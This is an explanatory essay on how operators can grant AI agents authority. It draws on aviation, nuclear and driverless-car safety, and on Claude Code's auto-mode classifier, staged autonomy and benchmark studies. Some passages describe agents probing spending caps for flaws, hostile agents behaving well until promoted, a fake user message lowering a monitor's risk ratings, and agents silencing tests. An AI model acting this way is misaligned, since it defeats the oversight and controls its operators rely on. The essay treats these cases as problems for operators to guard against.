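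In *Explicate '78*, a NASA report on that standard, Holloway and Graydon (2018) explain that software gets a level based on the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft. The level determines how many objectives the developers have to meet, such as tracing every requirement to its code and tests. The last column below gives these numbers for DO-178B, which DO-178C updated without substantially rewriting.

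| Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | A | 66 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 65 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 57 |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 28 |
| None | No limit | E | 0 |

The probabilities apply to failures of the aircraft's systems, and nobody has to show that the software meets them. That would be hard to show from the objectives, because a catastrophic failure has to be 100 times rarer than a hazardous one, but level A has only one more objective than level B. Level A does require people outside the development team to check more of the work.

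Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, asks how more evidence that software is correct can show that it fails less often. His answer is that careful development raises the chance that the software is perfect, meaning that it would never cause a safety failure however long it ran. For a system that acts on demand, such as one that shuts down a reactor, this gives

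chance of failure ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and typically require enough testing to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, and rely on careful development to make imperfection unlikely. If nuclear regulators accepted that good development gave even a 90% chance of perfection, they could reach the same overall figure by showing that imperfect software would fail less than once in 100 demands. By the rule of three, that takes 300 tests without a failure instead of 3,000.

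Rushby thinks the aviation approach works rather well, but doubts that it limits failures to one in a billion hours. From reported incidents, he suggests recent software may fail about once in 10 million hours, or more often. Essentially all the known failures came from wrong requirements, not programming mistakes.

No one could reasonably claim that a language model might be perfect, and it has no list of requirements that an engineer could trace to particular weights. The shop's refund cap, by contrast, needs only a few lines of code, and a programmer who had checked them might be 99% sure that nothing could get past it. Rushby recommends simple monitors on aircraft for this reason. If the agent tries to overspend on 1 day in 1,000, and there is a 1% chance that the cap has a flaw, the chance of an overspend on a given day is at most 1 in 100,000. This holds only if the agent is no more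 likely to try when the cap has a flaw.

### Controls that a pilot can overpower

Engineers can also limit the damage from an automatic system by restricting how much control it has. Many helicopters have a device that steadies them by adding small corrections to the pilot's control inputs. Designers commonly let it use only about a tenth of the controls' full travel. If a fault drives the device to its limit in the wrong direction (a "hardover"), the helicopter lurches, but the pilot still has most of the travel left to correct it.

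Test pilots check such limits by deliberately causing a hardover and waiting a few seconds before they respond, because a hardover in normal flight would surprise the pilot. A slow device can safely have more authority than a fast one because it moves the controls less before the pilot reacts. The limit doesn't depend on how often the device fails. However, in a violent gust, when the pilot most wants help, the device may reach its limit and leave the rest of the correction to the pilot.

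### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing on the tail, to push the nose down.

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed and let it move the stabiliser by up to about 0.6 degrees. During development, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further for the same effect, and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. Boeing also removed the requirement for a second signal, from a sensor that measured the force of the turn, so one faulty sensor could set off MCAS.

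This happened on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The limit of 2.5 degrees applied to each activation, not to the total. When the pilots moved the stabiliser back with their trim switches, MCAS waited five seconds and, if the sensor still showed a steep angle, moved it again. Two activations that nobody reversed could take the stabiliser close to the end of its travel. The FAA (2022) lists these repeated commands as a safety issue in its review of the aircraft, along with the single sensor and the authority MCAS had over the stabiliser. The shop would make the same mistake if it capped each refund at $300 but set no daily total.

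The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessments as MCAS went from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive". Boeing had also reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft without checking closely enough that they still applied, and the documents it gave the FAA did not include an evaluation of MCAS as a complete function.

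Boeing had classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a major failure. The rule against single points of failure covers only catastrophic failures, so this classification allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor. When a method uses severity to decide how rigorous the other safety work must be, misjudging severity can weaken all of that work, so severity has to be reassessed when the system gains authority.

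The FAA was in a poor position to notice the problem. According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had failed to submit certification documents on changes to MCAS, including its much greater power to lower the nose. A later audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that limitations in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

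The assessment also relied heavily on the pilots. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to estimate how often crews make mistakes, so specialists judge whether pilots would recognise the problem and could manage the response. If so, the analysis treats the response as successful. Boeing had assumed that pilots would immediately correct the stabiliser's position, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the crews on the accident flights hadn't acted as expected. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests of an unintended activation had left out the false sensor reading and the alarms it would set off.

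According to the Qatari newspaper The Peninsula, Boeing and the FAA also considered how pilots would react to a stabiliser moving at 0.20 degrees per second, but MCAS moved it at 0.27. If a pilot took four seconds to respond, the stabiliser would have moved 1.08 degrees instead of 0.8.

Boeing's revised MCAS is a limited-authority system again. It compares readings from two sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too steep, and can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract by pulling back on the control column.

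### Nuclear power and the most dramatic accident

Nuclear engineers start from a list of accidents that a plant has to withstand, known as design-basis accidents. The most famous is a sudden, complete break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water to the reactor. The designer doesn't have to estimate how likely this break is, but has to show that emergency cooling would keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), even without electricity from outside the plant. Under the single-failure criterion, the designer must also assume that one component of the emergency system fails, so a plant that needs one emergency pump has at least two.

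In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published WASH-1400, a study that tried to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, led the study. His team listed events that could start an accident and followed each one through the safety systems meant to respond, any of which might work or fail. For example, if a small pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation and emergency cooling then fails 1 time in 100, that sequence damages the reactor's core once in 100,000 years. Adding up the rates for all the sequences gives the total risk. Engineers call this method probabilistic risk assessment.

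WASH-1400 estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Small leaks, ordinary disturbances such as power failures, and mistakes by the plant's staff contributed more to this risk than a huge pipe break did. Regulators had concentrated on the pipe break, the most dramatic accident, and largely assumed that a plant that could survive it could survive anything smaller.

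A fire earlier that year at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had exposed another gap. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to some foam. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables and disabled the emergency core cooling for one reactor, so the operators had to cool it with other pumps. Having a backup for every component doesn't help much if one fire can damage the cables to both the component and its backup.

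In 1978 a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed WASH-1400's method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The study's team had little data on rare failures and had to make rough assumptions about how often one cause would disable several systems. The overall risk estimate also left out any accident the team had not thought of. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

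Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. WASH-1400 had pointed to this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error. But the emergency cooling that regulators had required would probably have prevented the damage if the operators had left it running.

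In a 1995 policy statement, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to use probabilistic risk assessment more widely, as far as the methods and data allowed, to complement its existing rules and layers of protection. Risk estimates could support new requirements or help remove unnecessary ones. Advocates of the method had shown that planning for an assumed worst case can divert attention from more likely accidents, but critics had shown that a risk estimate covers only the accidents its analysts include, and that a good barrier may also stop others.

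The shop's owner would repeat the regulators' mistake by capping the loss on the agent's worst day and ignoring small daily overpayments.

### How far the comparison holds

An aircraft's automatic systems have much narrower jobs than most agents. MCAS could malfunction in few ways other than moving the stabiliser when it shouldn't or failing to move it when it should. The FAA notes that a system's possible malfunctions can be simple even when its design is very complex. For example, a system that predicts windshear (a sudden change in the wind) may run complicated software, but it can fail only by giving false alerts, misleading information or no prediction. The shop's refund agent is fairly similar because its tools accept only a few inputs, but an agent with a browser can fail in many more ways, since one click might post a message, sell shares or delete a photo album.

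Another difference is that the FAA's guidance explicitly excludes sabotage from the outside events a manufacturer has to consider. Its calculations can treat failures as independent partly because lightning is no more likely to strike an aircraft whose backup has already failed. An attacker would look for such a weakness, and a capable agent might too. If the shop's agent tested the cap for flaws and tried to overspend only after finding one, the owner could no longer multiply 1 in 1,000 by 1 in 100. The chance of an eventual overspend could be as high as 1 in 100, the chance that the cap has a flaw.

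Records are also less informative for agents. Rushby attributes much of aviation's success to thorough accident investigations and slow change, with new generations of aircraft arriving 10 or 20 years apart. Developers replace models much more often, so a model has little time to build a comparable record. The one-in-a-billion target shouldn't carry over to agents, because nobody has the data or the independence needed to calculate such a figure for them.

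Agents are easier to make safe than aircraft or reactors in one respect. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so both need systems that keep working through a failure. The shop can usually stop its agent and let customers wait until morning. A hospital that relied on an agent to check prescriptions overnight would be able to stop it less safely, and would have more need for the checks to continue through a failure.

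The idea that the severity of a failure should decide which evidence counts applies to AI agents too. A few months of good results may be enough if a failure can cost only $40, but not if it can empty the account. This approach doesn't require a precise failure rate, and it works even if someone is attacking the agent.

MCAS also shows why an operator should repeat the analysis whenever an agent gains authority. If the shop raises its daily cap from $5,000 to $40,000 because of the faulty kettles, checking the account once a day may no longer be reasonable. If the owner is relying on an employee to notice a failure and stop the agent, the owner should stage one on a busy afternoon, without warning, and time the employee's response.

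Rushby explains that the FAA certifies only complete aircraft and engines, never software alone, because many dangerous situations come from unexpected interactions between systems that seemed separate. For the same reason, an operator should approve an agent together with its tools, its credentials and the services it uses.

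## Letting a good record earn an agent more authority

Aviation regulators also relax limits on aircraft as evidence of reliability builds up. Twin-engine airliners once had to stay within an hour's flight of an airport in case an engine failed. In 1985, after years of data showing how rarely jet engines shut down in flight, the FAA began approving routes up to two hours from an airport, and it later allowed longer distances. An operator who never expands an AI agent's permissions on the basis of its record gives up this kind of benefit.

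### Moving up one stage at a time

Operators usually let a good record earn an agent more authority through staged autonomy. The agent starts with read-only access, then may propose actions, then carry them out once a person approves, and finally act alone. The operator asks for evidence before moving it to each new stage. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes typical stages, plus a final one for agents that may pass some of their authority to other agents. It defines autonomy separately from permission, so two agents that may both issue refunds can be at different stages.

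For the shop, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the refund agent does | Evidence the owner wants |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Reads claims and orders, writes summaries | It opens only the orders that a claim concerns |
| Propose | Recommends a refund while staff decide separately | Its recommendations match the staff's decisions or turn out better |
| Act with approval | Pays once an employee approves | Few rejections, from employees who catch false claims planted as a check |
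| Act alone | Pays up to the daily cap | Clean weekly samples and no serious incident |

At 50 refunds a day, the agent makes 3,000 recommendations in 60 days. If none is harmful, the rule of three puts the rate of harmful refunds below about 1 in 1,000, or one every 20 days. With each refund capped at $300, the expected loss from failures that happen one at a time is at most $15 a day. Paying an employee $20 an hour to spend two minutes approving each refund costs the shop $33 a day. The owner therefore has good reason to let the agent act alone, since employee approval costs more than these losses.

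The record from one stage doesn't fully carry over to the next, though. An agent that can only recommend refunds has no money to misuse. A careless agent will be just as careless at this stage, but a hostile one could behave well until it is allowed to issue refunds itself.

The Agentic Trust Framework, from an industry group, the Cloud Security Alliance, names its four levels after jobs, from "intern" to "principal". The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions* lists what an agent needs for promotion: good performance, security testing, proven business value, a clean incident record and sign-off from management. Demotion is faster. According to *Agentic Trust*, a critical incident at any level sends the agent back to intern, and three minor incidents in one evaluation period lower it by one level. These rules shorten the time a failing agent keeps its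 authority, but they can't prevent the incident that triggers them. *Trust, Then Autonomy*, a practitioner's essay, therefore pairs promotion by evidence with oversight that doesn't depend on the model being aligned.

Feng and colleagues also define five levels, but an agent doesn't have to work its way up through them. Each level is defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. In their running example, someone asks an agent to help them understand how generative AI has affected the American economy, and the agent has the same model and tools at every level. As an operator, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. As a collaborator, the user splits the work with the agent and can take over its part at any time. As a consultant, the user comments while the agent plans and does the research.

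A user who wants to learn the subject may prefer an agent with little autonomy, however good it is. Low autonomy also suits high-stakes expert work, where somebody has to be accountable for each decision. By contrast, *Defining AI Agents* describes a scheme by Morris and colleagues in which higher levels of autonomy come with more advanced capabilities. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a separate choice from capability, which is more convincing because a good score removes one objection to more autonomy but doesn't give anyone a reason to want it. They also propose autonomy certificates, which an outside body would issue to tell other developers and other agents how an agent behaves. A certificate that an agent always asks before it pays would be more useful to a shop than another benchmark score.

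### Claude Code's auto mode

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as read-only by default, with the user approving each command and file change. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic gave it more authority by starting new sessions on several plans in auto mode, in which a classifier, itself a language model, approves actions instead of the user.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a classifier checks the agent's actions. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder need no check. For almost everything else, a fast first pass decides whether to allow the action, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, a slower pass reasons about it and makes the final decision. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files it has read. The agent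 therefore can't persuade the classifier to allow an action, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude has to find another way or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was approval fatigue, which is when people see so many requests that they stop reading them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so they push back when a request seems worth reading. Many had also stopped reviewing requests entirely, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

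To find out what reviewers miss, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

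In this study, requiring both a person and the classifier to approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0%, with auto mode alone, to 89.6%. The testers blocked just 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, so the other 110 would still have got through.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database, and probably paid less attention. Data from real use supports the same conclusion. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may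 have been doing different work, and because a model did the grading.

Auto mode's miss rate depends a good deal on what it has to catch. In Anthropic's earlier figures, it let through 17% of the dangerous actions Claude had attempted in real sessions by going further than the user wanted. The sample was only 52 actions, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Apollo Research later attacked the classifier with invented misbehaviour, and Anthropic's changes cut the miss rate from 12% to 7%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test, found far more misses on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

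In another test, Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This result shows little about how well the classifier works, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with no permission checks, leaving almost nothing for it to stop.

### What these figures can justify

The data support replacing a tired reviewer with the classifier. Suppose Claude proposes one dangerous command a month on a developer's computer. A reviewer like the testers would let through about ten a year, and auto mode would let through between one and two. A developer who insisted on human approval out of caution would therefore be less safe.

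A low miss rate does not limit damage, because one missed command can delete a database. The rate is the same whether the command can reach a scratch file or a company's only copy of its records. People also give an agent more to do once they no longer have to watch it. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions. If auto mode led a developer to run eight times as much work, about as many dangerous commands would get through as before.

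Anthropic still recommends reviewing Claude's actions by hand for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, and some customers do. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, switches auto mode off for that work and checks every call. At Nuro, which develops driverless cars, engineers forbid the most dangerous commands and let the classifier screen the rest. Both apply the ceiling version of the argument, relying on a measured error rate for ordinary work and on manual review or a ban where a single error would do serious damage.

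The study also matters for staged autonomy, because approvals are part of an agent's record. Suppose the shop's staff approve 3,000 refunds and find nothing harmful. The rate of harmful refunds is below about 1 in 1,000 if staff catch every one. But if they catch only 13.6%, as the testers did, the rate could still be 1 in 136, or about one every three days. This is why the table includes planted false claims. It is also a reason to have staff keep making their own decisions, before seeing the agent's recommendation, for as long as possible.

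There is some evidence that people can supervise agents well without approving each action. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically than new users do, but also interrupt more often. Someone who watches the work and steps in when it goes wrong may notice more than someone clicking through prompts. This only prevents harm if there is time to step in, and deleting PocketOS's database took nine seconds.

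### Waymo's record

Driverless cars make a better case for relying on measured reliability than any software agent does. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour can kill a pedestrian, and no spending cap or narrower credential will change that. The argument for assuming failure, if applied strictly, would keep both driverless cars and the bus company's buses off the road.

California allows self-driving cars onto its roads in stages. A company needs one permit to test with a driver, another to test without one, and a third to deploy. According to an analysis from the California State Assembly, 36 companies have the first permit, six have received the second and three the third. Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver. A company with all three permits still needs approval to expand. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* reports that the state's Department of Motor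 Vehicles (DMV) approved a new vehicle and new areas, including San Diego and Sacramento, in November 2025. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, approved the matching passenger-safety plan in August 2026 (CPUC, 2026).

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, adjusted for where in each city its cars go. Its cars were in 183 crashes that injured someone, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 expected of average human drivers over the same distance. They were in 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 58 expected of human drivers.

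Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports on an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that covered about 50 million of the earlier miles. The study found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, although Waymo did worse than human drivers in Austin.

If Waymo's rides replaced trips by ordinary drivers, keeping its cars off the road until someone had made their worst case tolerable would have led to about 840 more crashes with injuries. A rule that assumed failure would therefore have harmed people who had never heard of it.

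The record can justify this much confidence because injury crashes happen often enough to compare rates. Human drivers in these cities have nearly four per million miles, so a few million miles already provide some evidence. Deaths are much rarer, at a little over one per 100 million miles for American drivers. They would have about three over as many miles as Waymo's whole record covers, which is too few for a firm comparison.

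Then, on November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from driving on California's freeways without a human driver. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes another incident, on Highway 280, in which a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The DMV had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, and the company's fixes hadn't stopped the incidents. Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in every other city.

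Because all the cars in the fleet run the same software, three of them made the same mistake at the same closure, and the suspension applied to every car, including those that had never encountered a traffic cone on a freeway. When a human driver ignores a road closure, other people can still drive. Common-cause failure therefore makes a fleet's record more fragile than the combined records of as many people.

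The 271 million miles also provided no evidence about this situation. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. Misreading cones at a closure is far more dangerous at 65 miles an hour, among road workers, than on a city street, though the two closures may look alike to a regulator reading a summary. The refund agent's record could have the same gap, since a year of good decisions about lost parcels is weak evidence of how the agent will handle a faulty batch of kettles.

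The DMV's response fit the evidence well. Waymo can still operate on city streets, where its record is good. On freeways it has gone back a stage and will continue testing with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). An operator could likewise grant an agent authority separately for each kind of task and withdraw it for one kind without affecting the others.

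### Scores and mandatory checks

Anyone who grants an agent authority based on evidence needs a rule for deciding what the evidence allows the agent to do. A simple rule is to add up several weighted measures of risk and let the agent act if the total is below a threshold. The alternative is to require the agent to pass every check in a set.

When an agent's results are combined into a weighted total, good results on some measures can make up for a terrible result on another (Zabolotnii, 2026, *Trust Is Not a Score*). In an example from one vendor's documentation, software quarantines a message if its weighted total reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be asking for someone's password gets through if the other measures add nothing, because that measure has a weight of 0.45 and the total is only 0.38.

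Zabolotnii built 174 cases in which a coding agent proposes to write a file. Half were legitimate, and half contained a planted fault, such as a hidden password or a change that quietly disables a test. With weights and a threshold taken from the vendor's example, the score let through 56 of the 63 faults that should have been blocked and all 24 that should have gone to a person for review. The mandatory checks let through none of the 63. They missed 7 of the 24 until Zabolotnii improved them using the same cases.

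But the score did exactly as well as the checks once Zabolotnii lowered its threshold. Suppose each measure is 1 for a warning and 0 otherwise, and the weights are 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45. If the threshold is 0.25 or less, any single warning blocks the action, so the score works as a set of mandatory checks. If the threshold is higher, an action that triggers only the lightest measure is allowed. The important choice is whether good results can cancel a warning, and an owner can make it with either kind of rule.

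Then a model from another company wrote 124 new cases, which included 79 faults, without seeing the checks. The mandatory checks and the well-tuned score let through the same 35 faults, because neither rule can act on a fault that triggers no warning. Some of the 35 were arguable, such as obviously fake passwords that the checks are designed to ignore, but 16 were real gaps. In eight of these, the agent silenced tests in a way that nobody had written a detector for.

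A good record is a seriously limited basis for giving an agent more authority, because it covers only what somebody thought to measure. The shop could require a low error rate, polite replies and no complaints, and still promote an agent that had been leaking addresses all along. A cap on refunds limits how much the agent can refund even if nobody detects its errors.

Scores that a model produces can also be manipulated. Zabolotnii describes a research system that paused any action a monitoring model rated 3 out of 10 or higher for risk. When its developers inserted a fake message from the user, the average rating of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the rating fell below 3.

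### Limits taken from past behaviour

An agent's history can also help set its limits. Du and colleagues designed RATION to give each task an allowance and track how much of it the agent has used. Some limits come from the user's request. If the user asks for one email to a named colleague, RATION blocks an email to anyone else. Other limits come from earlier runs of similar tasks. RATION lets the agent use only the tools that such tasks have needed, and sets thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something, and the amount of text the model processes. Each threshold is the 95th percentile of the earlier runs, the level that only 1 run in 20 exceeded.

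When an action goes past a threshold, RATION holds it and asks the agent to reconsider instead of ending the task, then raises that threshold to 1.5 times its previous value. On AgentDyn, the benchmark by Li and colleagues on which CaMeL couldn't complete any tasks, RATION cut the share of successful attacks from 53.7% to 1.4%. Without attacks, the agent completed 63.3% of the tasks with RATION and 68.3% with no restrictions. On a harder benchmark that covers 14 kinds of work, the share of successful attacks fell from 38.7% to 16.5%.

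Most of that protection came from limits taken from the user's request, which by themselves cut the rate of successful attacks on AgentDyn to 9.1%. Adding the list of usual tools lowered the rate to 5.9%, and adding the thresholds lowered it to 1.4%. However, the thresholds also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%, and they stopped no further attacks in telecoms tasks from the harder benchmark.

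RATION's thresholds slow an agent down but don't cap its total actions. Suppose the shop's agent normally makes at most 10 refunds in a task. If it insists each time RATION prompts it to reconsider, its threshold reaches about 76 after five holds and 577 after ten. The delay may be enough for a confused agent to change course. In two of Jha and colleagues' scenarios, where a web page is missing or refuses requests, RATION eliminated the unsafe behaviour. The owner can limit the loss from an agent that keeps insisting only by setting a total, which RATION then enforces with a block.

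On the afternoon of the faulty kettles, the thresholds would work better than a fixed cap because they would trigger a check on the unusual number of refunds and then let them continue. The shop could sensibly use both, with thresholds based on past behaviour to catch odd days early and a cap set at the most it can afford to lose.

### When the developer updates the model

An agent's record, like a test result, strictly applies only to the model that produced it. Under the Agentic Trust Framework, changing the model resets the whole evaluation. Zabolotnii's rules for single actions are similar. A person's approval covers only the versions they reviewed, so it lapses if the software, the policy or the proposed action changes before the agent acts.

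Fully resetting the record for each new model is safe, but it can defeat the purpose of keeping one. If the shop needed 60 days to collect 3,000 refund decisions and the developer released a new model every two months, the agent would never finish its probation. The owner would then either refuse the updates, including those that fix security problems, or stop resetting the record.

Some of the evidence is quick to replace. The shop can run the new model on its 3,000 stored requests for about $1,350. It can also have the new model recommend refunds for a week while the old one continues to issue them. If they agree on 98% of 350 refunds, an employee only has to read the seven cases where the update changed something. Neither test would show how the new model handles situations that didn't come up in the stored requests or during that week.

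Waymo approves every software release separately, then uses its crash record to check whether the approval process works. The 271 million miles in that record come from many releases, so they partly reflect Waymo's ability to update its software without making it worse. An agent developer could build the same kind of record, but slowly. After 20 updates without a serious new fault, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next update introduces one is still about 14%.

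How much an update matters depends on the cap on the agent's daily payments. Suppose the owner thinks an update has a 5% chance of introducing a fault that makes the agent pay out everything it can on 1 day in 100. With a cap of $5,000 a day, the update adds $2.50 a day to the expected loss, and the owner can install it and monitor the agent. With no cap and $2 million in the account, it adds $1,000 a day. Ruling out the fault would take 300 days without such a payout, and by then the developer will probably have released another model.
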